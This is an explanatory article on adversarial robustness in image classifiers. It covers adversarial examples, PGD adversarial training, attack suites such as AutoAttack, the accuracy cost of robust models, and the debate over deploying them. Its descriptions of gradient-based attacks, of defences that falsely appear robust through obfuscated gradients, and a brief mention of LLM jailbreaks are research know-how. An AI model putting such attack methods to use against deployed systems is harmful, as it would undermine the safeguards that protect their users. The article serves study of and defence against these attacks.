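# Accuracy and compute costs of adversarial robustness as an argument against deploying robust models

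## What is worst-case robustness, and what is the case against paying for it?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. They call an altered input that causes an error an adversarial example, and the change is often too slight for a person to see. The robustness is "worst-case" because testers look for the most damaging change an attacker could make, whereas an ordinary accuracy test uses a sample of normal inputs.

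Researchers can train models that withstand many such changes, though far from all. These models usually make more mistakes on normal inputs, and training them takes several times more compute. Some researchers and practitioners conclude that most organisations should not accept these drawbacks, because attacks of this kind are rare.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced the most familiar case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the model's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as reported in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

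The shifts did damage because of their direction. For every pixel, Goodfellow and his co-authors worked out whether a higher or lower value would raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and moved the pixel that way. In a simple model that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results, shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. Even though ε is tiny, the total can move a long way because a photograph has many thousands of input values. The researchers argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model for the same method to work on them.

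Whether a model counts as robust depends on what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask researchers who propose a defence to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For example, a maker of antivirus software may care only about attackers who want malicious programs to pass as harmless, and not about those who want harmless programs flagged as malicious. The attacker may have a full copy of the model ("white-box" access) or may only be able to send it inputs and read the answers ("black-box" access). Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

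The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change an image. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. Researchers use 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and usually 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories. Another version limits the overall size of the change across all pixels, so the attacker may change some pixels much more than others.

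Real attackers face no such limit. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as necessary, as long as it still does harm. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-change threat models match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too. That seems right, but a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against the freer attacker. An organisation that adopts a model trained for robustness at 8/255 therefore gets protection against only one class of attack, with no assurance about the rest.

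Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so attacks turn a correct answer into a wrong one for about 18 of every 100 images. To measure how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust, one also needs the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model, trained without any defence. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models almost never report it.

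Robust accuracy takes the worst case for each image and averages the results over all images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% does not show which inputs are easiest to attack, or how small a change would make the model misclassify them.

### Training a robust model

The main method is adversarial training: training the model on adversarial examples that the training program generates afresh as the model learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a one-step attack, and cut one digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The version that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

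$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the model's weights, δ the attacker's change and *L* the loss. For each image, the inner part searches for the allowed change that maximizes the loss, which is the attacker's task. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Standard training has the same outer part but no inner search.

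An exact inner search is out of reach for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The step moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and the procedure repeats. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses typical settings: a random start, then ten steps of 2/255 each, with ε set to 8/255. Without the projection, ten steps could move a pixel by 20/255. The program updates the weights only after all ten steps, so a round of this training takes, by the paper's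 count, nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

PGD might miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 75.28% on Bunzel's list, because the attacks were different, but the two give an idea of how much the field has improved on its standard test problem.

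### Measuring robustness

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020) that the problem is NP-hard for the usual budgets, even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient method is known. Evaluators instead run attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. This count is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because adding a better attack can only lower it.

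A good robustness score may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack got stuck. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example of a stuck attack. One published model produced such large output scores that the computer rounded its gradient to zero at almost every pixel, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the output scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and made the robustness measurement much more accurate.

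Researchers therefore want defences tested with adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Almost all thirteen had come with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors, yet most added no robustness. The attacks required no new techniques, only care in fitting known ones to each defence, and Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that this work cannot be automated.

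That leaves a practical problem, because hand-made attacks are slow and hard to compare across models. AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein built, is a partial answer. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a form of PGD that sets its own step size, on the usual loss
- the same search on a loss that rescaling the model's scores cannot affect
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces an error
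- a black-box attack that uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a suite of attacks they propose as a minimum test for new defences. A version that used slightly more compute gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model. With the standard suite, robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the reported figure for 13 models.

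RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests many models with AutoAttack under fixed perturbation budgets. It excludes some designs, such as classifiers with random components, because they tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outside researchers, and if one reduces a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure. Its figures are about as trustworthy as any in the field, but they are still upper bounds on a model's worst-case accuracy.

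Language models fit this scheme badly. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. The attacker may write anything, so there is no natural budget, and "harmful" output has no formal definition against which to score success. They also report that people find stronger attacks than automated search does. Language models therefore have no measure nearly as precise as robust accuracy.

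### The argument against deploying robust models

The argument runs as follows:

1. Robust models get fewer ordinary inputs right than comparable standard models.
2. Robust models cost more to train.
3. Attacks on most deployed systems are rare.
4. Cheaper protections exist against many of the attacks that do come.
5. So most deployers should not use robust models.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) give the fullest statement of this argument in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They put a first version online in 2023 and presented the paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. A milder view is common. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, tells organisations that they cannot maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness and must set priorities case by case. Raff and his co-authors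 go further and say how organisations should usually choose.

The case against robustness rests mainly on the fact that a robust model is less accurate on ordinary inputs but helps only when someone attacks it. In Bunzel's comparisons with similar standard architectures, the average loss in accuracy ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. Raff and colleagues think attackers mostly have easier options. For example, a malware author can buy "packing" software that disguises a program's code, without studying the detector's gradients.

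The less burdensome protections that Raff and colleagues suggest are mostly outside the model. A service can require a credit card at sign-up, which makes the long series of trial queries needed for a black-box attack riskier for the attacker. It can retrain the model every quarter, so that attacks developed against the old version may no longer work. Staff can also check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which doesn't stop attacks but limits how many could go unnoticed. For a voice-login system that a specially made sound can deceive, they suggest accepting only devices that the customer has already registered. They admit that all these measures have drawbacks, such as annoying users or making work for engineers.

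The five lines leave out an assumption about stakes. If one successful attack does as much damage as thousands of ordinary mistakes, attacks can be rare and still cause most of the losses. Raff and colleagues recognize this. A bank can often recover money that it lent to an honest customer in error, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not help. They give a formula for when robustness becomes worthwhile, based on the attack rate, the accuracy gap and the costs of the two kinds of error. They also name exceptions to their advice: governments, banks, and companies whose models other firms build into their own products.

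Three replies challenge the conclusion:

- Rare attacks can do so much damage that expected cost still favours the robust model.
- Attackers will come later even if few have come so far, since, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) puts it, the risks grow as models enter systems that give someone an incentive to manipulate them.
- Robust training may give a model better internal representations of its inputs, which would be worth having with no attacker in sight.

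These arguments concern deployment, not whether robustness is worth measuring or researching. Despite their criticisms, Raff and colleagues support the research. They write that even if no real attack ever occurred, adversarial examples would raise a basic scientific question about what models learn and why. Defence against a real attacker is only one of three reasons Carlini and colleagues give for measuring robustness. Another is to compare models with people, since a classifier can beat people on ordinary images but do no better than guessing on images that anyone would find easy.

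Their remaining reason concerns safety where no attacker exists. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack searches for it directly. A deployer who accepts every premise of the argument and ships the standard model can still run that search before release.

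## How much ordinary accuracy does a robust model lose?

The average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points come from 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Bunzel calculated each model's accuracy gap by subtracting its clean accuracy from that of a standard model. The models fall into four settings. Three use the per-pixel limit (ℓ∞), and the fourth limits the overall size of the change (ℓ2), measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories.

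| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to median standard model | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

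The gaps look larger when expressed as relative increases in errors. A standard CIFAR-10 model with 96% clean accuracy gets 4 of every 100 images wrong. Losing 7.6 points lowers its accuracy to 88.4% and raises its errors to 11.6 per 100, nearly three times as many. A service that sorts 10,000 images a day would go from 400 mistakes to 1,160. On ImageNet the gap is a little wider, but errors rise only by about half, from roughly 18% to 27%, because the standard models already make so many. The gap in points is the right figure for a cost-benefit analysis because it gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 images.

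### Which standard model to compare with

Bunzel took most of the standard scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The best standard model there gets 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The average robust model makes about 25 times as many errors as that model, but about three times as many as standard models with the same architecture.

Comparing models with the same architecture (the number, size and arrangement of a network's layers) gives an estimate of the effect of robust training. The gap to the best model also includes differences in size, design and training data, so it matters mainly to the few organisations that would otherwise have deployed the leaderboard's top entry. The median is a more realistic alternative, and using it cuts the gap on ImageNet almost in half, but it depends on which results people happened to submit, and these range from 38.1% to 91.0% on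 ImageNet.

Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best standard model published by the same year, to be fair to older work. This barely changed the gaps, because standard models had already reached 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2020 and 91% on ImageNet by 2022.

The same-architecture gap is the natural one to use in the argument against deploying robust models, but it rests on the weakest data. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact design, so Bunzel used a related design instead. Many of the leading robust models use WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, and are compared with WideResNet-40-8, which has 40 layers and half the width. With only the exact matches, the gaps are slightly larger on CIFAR-10 (7.9 and 4.0 points) and smaller on CIFAR-100 (14.0 points). The ImageNet matches are all exact.

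The average CIFAR-100 gap of 17.5 points is probably too high. Bunzel lists the top CIFAR-100 model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A similar standard network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest CIFAR-100 gap, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same apparent mistake of using a CIFAR-10 baseline. Six of the 38 models share the top model's design, and giving all six a baseline of 80.75% would lower the average gap to about 15 points.

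Some of Bunzel's captions also conflict with the tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for CIFAR-100, where the average is 66.6%. The standard reference in the ImageNet chart is 93.58%, which is higher than the accuracy of the best standard model in the tables. The tables agree with RobustBench where the two overlap, so the captions are more likely to be wrong.

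Comparing robust and standard models of the same design still leaves some doubt about the accuracy loss, because two teams can train the same design and get different results. Bunzel reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a standard WideResNet-28-10, while the undefended copy on RobustBench gets 94.78%. That difference of 1.2 points is small compared with an 8-point loss, but it is more than half of a 2-point loss.

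The choice of baseline also matters for the exceptions. Bunzel reports that only two robust models beat their same-architecture baseline, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 (ℓ2) and 0.39 on ImageNet, though a third, ahead by 0.17, appears elsewhere in the text. The 0.40-point lead is over a substitute baseline and amounts to 40 images in a test set of 10,000. The ImageNet baseline was trained with a recipe that its publishers have since improved. These results are not good evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy.

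### The same network trained both ways

In a cleaner test, one team trains the same network with and without the defence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *PRBench*, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Standard training gave 94.85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with PGD gave 83.83% clean accuracy and 46.34% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by 11 points, so the error rate on clean images roughly tripled, from 5.2% to 16.2%.

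The loss depends on the version of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tried six versions, whose clean accuracy ranged from 73.98% to 87.55%. The version with the highest clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 44.77%, about four points below the highest robust accuracy of the six. A deployer can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by accepting a little less robustness.

Protecting a model against random noise lowers clean accuracy far less than protecting it against attacks. When the researchers trained the network on images with random changes inside the budget, clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 94.17%. The resulting model kept 99% of its correct answers under random changes of that size, but it still misclassified every image under AutoAttack. An organisation that worries about poor cameras but not about attackers has little reason to accept the full 11-point loss.

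On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) makes a similar comparison for transformers, a newer family of networks. Three sizes of one design reached between 80.36% and 82.65% accuracy with standard training. The researchers estimate that adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 10 points, which is close to Bunzel's 8.5.

The loss also depends on the perturbation budget. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of network designs and training methods, includes adversarial training on ImageNet with a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one. At that budget, adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks, the older family that includes ResNet. The gaps in Bunzel's table were measured at much larger budgets.

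### The most robust models available

Leaderboard averages include old, failed models as well as current ones. The 98 "robust" CIFAR-10 models include four with robust accuracy below 2% on RobustBench and one with clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Someone choosing a model today would ignore these. The ten most robust models in the same setting average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points above the average for the full list, and the ten most robust on ImageNet average 77.94%.

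The CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy on Bunzel's list, 75.28%, comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. They took the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained and added an operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. In their tests, clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%. But a stronger attack cuts the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second, behind the original network, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

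The top robust model is a WideResNet-94-16, and nobody has published the clean accuracy of that exact design under standard training, so its loss has to be measured against other standard models. Its clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower than that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, and it makes about a third more errors. It is 5.8 points less accurate than the best standard model and makes more than twelve times as many errors.

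The lower figure probably understates the loss, because Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to the training data that the smaller network did not have, and a standard model might improve with them too. The synthetic images may also make the robust accuracies at the top of the leaderboard higher than the same models would achieve on new photographs. *Rethinking RobustBench* reports that such images resemble the test images more closely than the original training data do, and that training on the most similar 1% can give about as much robustness as training on the full set.

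Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large transformer on a web-scale collection of images. On ImageNet, this model, which is not on Bunzel's list, has 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 78.8% and 62.1% for the best robust model on the list. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of Bunzel's median standard model (82.6%) but seven points below that of the best standard model.

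In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues challenged the CIFAR-10 record in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They trained a network of coupled oscillators, which pull one another towards a common state, and used no adversarial examples. They report 76.63% robust accuracy and 86.81% clean accuracy. Because the network starts from random internal states, they used a version of AutoAttack made for randomised models, so the result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

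The record probably still stands. Habibi and colleagues also tested their network on adversarial examples made against an ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy fell to 70.59%, even though this attack used no knowledge of their network. The main test evidently missed some damaging changes, as the researchers acknowledge. The 70.59% is already below the leader's 73.71%, and the new network's clean accuracy is also almost seven points lower.

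On CIFAR-100, models with similar robustness can lose different amounts of ordinary accuracy. The first model on RobustBench's list has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The third, MixedNUTS, combines a standard classifier with a robust one and has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about eight points higher and its robust accuracy less than one point lower, but it has to run two networks.

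### Which categories lose the most

An average gap can hide large differences between categories. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 in both ways and counted errors by category. The data contain equal numbers of each category, so shortage of examples cannot explain the differences. These are the two hardest and the two easiest categories for the standard model:

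| Category | Standard model: errors on ordinary images | Robust model: errors on ordinary images | Robust model: errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Robust training lowers ordinary accuracy by 23.5 percentage points on cats but only 4.3 on cars. Cats also gain the least accuracy under attack. The attack fooled the standard model on every image, while the robust model correctly classified 17% of cats and 66% of cars. In relative terms, though, the loss is similar, since the error rate roughly triples for both.

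Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of two equally common categories, one tightly clustered and the other widely spread. Even without robust training, the best straight boundary between them misclassifies more of the spread-out category. Robust training allows for an attacker who pushes every example towards the other side, so it places the boundary as if the two clusters were closer together. In this model, that moves the boundary further into the spread-out category, which gets more errors while the tight one gets fewer. The model explains why the accuracy gap between categories widens, but not why even the easy categories got worse on CIFAR-10.

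*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports this unevenness, across datasets, network designs and training schedules, and traces part of it to categories that look alike. The researchers gave weak categories more weight in training to even out the results, but this lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure the unevenness and lists several later training methods meant to reduce it.

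It is less clear whether robust training also harms some groups of people more than others. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less well, but they didn't test this. The risk is plausible wherever one group's images are harder for the standard model to classify. A company could check for it by measuring errors separately for each group.

### From benchmarks to products

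The average accuracy loss on a benchmark may be a poor guide to the loss in a particular product, because the loss varies by category. At Xu and colleagues' error rates, switching to the robust model would lower accuracy by about 20 points in an app that receives equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, but by only about four points in one that receives mostly photographs of cars.

Products also differ from the benchmarks in size and subject. Wang and colleagues complain that work on adversarial training has focused on small networks and low-resolution images like those in CIFAR-10. Their result suggests that scale can recover much of the lost accuracy, at least for a developer who can afford it. The image figures are even weaker evidence about fraud detectors or malware scanners, whose inputs are not images.

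The benchmarks suggest that robust training at the usual perturbation budgets will probably lower a typical image classifier's accuracy by several points, and by more when it has many categories to tell apart. A firmer estimate requires training a standard and a robust version on your own data and comparing them on the inputs your product receives.

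## Why is accuracy lost, and is the loss unavoidable?

If the accuracy loss comes from today's training methods, better methods could remove it and the argument against deploying robust models would weaken over time, but no method can remove a loss that comes from the data. Theorists have proved results that seem to support each view. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) think the loss is avoidable, but write that robust models would probably not be very useful if it were unavoidable.

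### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which every highly accurate model is easy to attack. Each input has a correct label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model must work out the label from two kinds of features (measured values):

- One strong feature equals the correct label with probability *q* and the opposite label otherwise. The researchers use *q* = 0.95 as their example.
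- Each of *d* weak features equals η*y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because η is small, a weak feature leans only slightly towards the correct label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted toward the label by η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 but leaves the shift at 0.03. A model that predicts the label from the sign of this average is therefore right on about 99.87% of inputs, compared with 95% for a model that uses only the strong feature.

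Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a +1 input shifts that feature's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features have the same distribution as those of a −1 input. The averaging model's accuracy drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature keeps its sign, because reversing it would take a change of more than 1.

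Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer model avoids the problem. If a model's clean accuracy is at least 1 − *e*, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,e$$

When *q* = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a model with 99% clean accuracy (*e* = 0.01) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof is a counting argument. Among 1,000 ordinary inputs, the strong feature is right and agrees with the weak features as a group in 950, and is wrong and conflicts with them in the other 50. A model with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so its prediction must match the weak features in at least 40 of the 50 conflicts, or 80%.

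The attacker then reverses the weak features of every input. The 950 inputs that had no conflict now have one, and nothing distinguishes these conflicts from the natural ones. The model therefore follows the weak features to the wrong label in at least 80% of them, which leaves at most 190 correct answers. In the other 50 inputs, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong label, so accuracy is at most 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. It is lower still if the model makes some of its 10 mistakes outside the natural conflicts.

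Gaining the last few points of clean accuracy sharply lowers the limit on robust accuracy. A model that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, and at 99% it can be at most 19%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to a model whose designer knows exactly how the data are generated.

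The researchers also proved that standard training of a simple linear classifier on this task gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training sets the weights of all the weak features to zero and gives 95% for both. The adversarially trained model loses clean accuracy because it doesn't use the weak features, which are useful on ordinary inputs but which an attacker can reverse.

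### Fragile features in real images

The example is relevant to real classifiers only if real images also contain many useful but fragile features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for them. They treat a feature *f* as any number that one can compute from an image *x*. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if some of that correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

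$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A fragile feature ("non-robust" in the paper) is useful but fails this second test. To find out whether such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from CIFAR-10 in which every label looks wrong:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target category, such as cat.
2. They altered the image slightly so that a standard model classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
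3. They labelled it "cat".
4. They trained a new network on such images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

When the researchers picked the target categories at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The network could only have reached that accuracy by learning from the tiny alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

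One objection is that the altered images might also contain visible evidence for their new labels, and the researchers concede that they contain a small amount. But in another version of the experiment, they gave every dog the same wrong label and did the same for the other categories, so visible shapes consistently pointed to wrong answers. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy, which is hard to explain without fragile features.

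Tsipras and colleagues observed the mechanism of their theorem in a simpler case, a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the attacker's budget. They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

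Fragile features probably explain much of the accuracy loss, but their existence does not make the loss inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model exists, even though robustness reduces accuracy in a very similar task. Robust training produces this model, while standard training produces a fragile one. Whether the loss is avoidable depends on whether the robust features alone are enough to identify every input.

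### Too little data

Part of the loss may come from a shortage of training examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two classes and *d* measurements per input, where each input is the centre of its class plus random noise. One labelled example is enough to learn a model with 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√*d*. The researchers proved that no learning algorithm can reach it with far fewer.

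A model trained on a single example uses that example, noise included, as its estimate of the class centre, so the estimate is slightly off in every measurement. On an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel, because they are unrelated to the noise in that input. An attacker who knows the model can shift each measurement in the direction that makes the errors add up. Averaging over *n* examples shrinks the errors by a factor of √*n*, and with enough examples they become too small for the attacker to exploit.

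The formula contains unknown constants, so it gives a rate of growth, not a number of images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a typical ImageNet input has about 150,000. The formula implies that the larger images would need about seven times as many examples as CIFAR-10 images at the same budget.

How much extra training data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every measurement is either +1 or −1. A model can undo small changes to these measurements by rounding each value, so it needs no more data than a standard model. They think this helps explain why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

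These results concern robust accuracy, but a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy, even if every adversarial example in the training set has the correct label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain how in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. A simplified version of their argument uses two inputs, *a* and *b*, and a true rule that the output equals *a*. Suppose the original training data contain no information about either input. The simplest rule that fits the data then gives both inputs a weight of zero.

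If we now add one correct training example in which *a* and *b* are both 1, so the output is 1, the simplest rule that fits it gives each input a weight of ½. The weight on *a* is now closer to its true value, but the weight on *b*, which had been exactly right, is now wrong. If *b* has more than three times the variance of *a* on ordinary inputs, the model's predictions get worse overall. Adversarial training adds many such examples, which give the model correct information about some directions but can make its guesses about others worse.

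On this account the loss should disappear with enough data. Raghunathan and colleagues did find on CIFAR-10 that the gap between standard and adversarial training narrowed as they used more labelled images. Earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues seem to show the opposite. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew.

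Both findings can be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and co-authors that, for small perturbation budgets, the gap widens and then closes as training data increases. If the budget is large enough for an attacker to change an input's correct answer, the gap never closes.

Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data. In robust self-training, a standard model labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and the developer runs adversarial training on these and the original training set. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method removes the trade-off in a linear setting without noise. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 additional images, it raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

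The additional data reduced the gap in clean accuracy between the standard and robust models from 7.9 points to 4.6, removing about two fifths of the loss, but used some additional compute. The 4.6-point figure compares the robust model with a standard model trained on the same extra images, which reaches 96.4%. Using the original standard model, at 95.2%, would give a gap of 3.4 points, but this comparison is unfair because only the robust model would have the extra data.

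### Do real images force the loss?

Yang and colleagues tried to settle the question by measuring how far apart the categories are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, which is also how the usual perturbation budget is measured. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different categories are 0.212 apart, and the budget of 8/255 is only 0.031. Even if an attacker moves both images towards each other by the full budget, they stay well apart. In all four datasets they measured, the separation was at least three times the budget after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

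Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever images from different categories are at least 2*r* apart. The classifier assigns each input to the category with the nearest image. If an attacker changes an image by at most *r*, it stays within *r* of its own category and at least *r* from every other. For CIFAR-10, *r* is 0.106, more than three times the change attackers are usually allowed. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. The task that Tsipras and colleagues invented does not meet the separation condition. Its two classes overlap because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its random noise can take any value.

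This reply is limited because the perfect classifier needs a complete list of the images in each category, including unseen ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the wider population of images.

A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same separation test, even though no highly accurate model for that task is robust. With 10,000 weak features, every pair among 50,000 sampled inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the most the attacker can change any feature (0.06). Wide separation between the images in a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the loss of accuracy is avoidable on new images.

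Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists because people classify images correctly and are not affected by changes too small to see. Tsipras and colleagues respond that the best models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If that is right, a robust model could match human accuracy but might still be less accurate than the best standard model. This would fit the theorem, in which only the last few points of accuracy depend on fragile features.

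The two theorems do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the data. Nobody has shown which assumption fits natural images better. The claims also differ less than they once did, because Tsipras and colleagues wrote in the 2019 conference version of their paper that an inherent tension between the two goals "exists", but changed this to "may exist" in a later revision.

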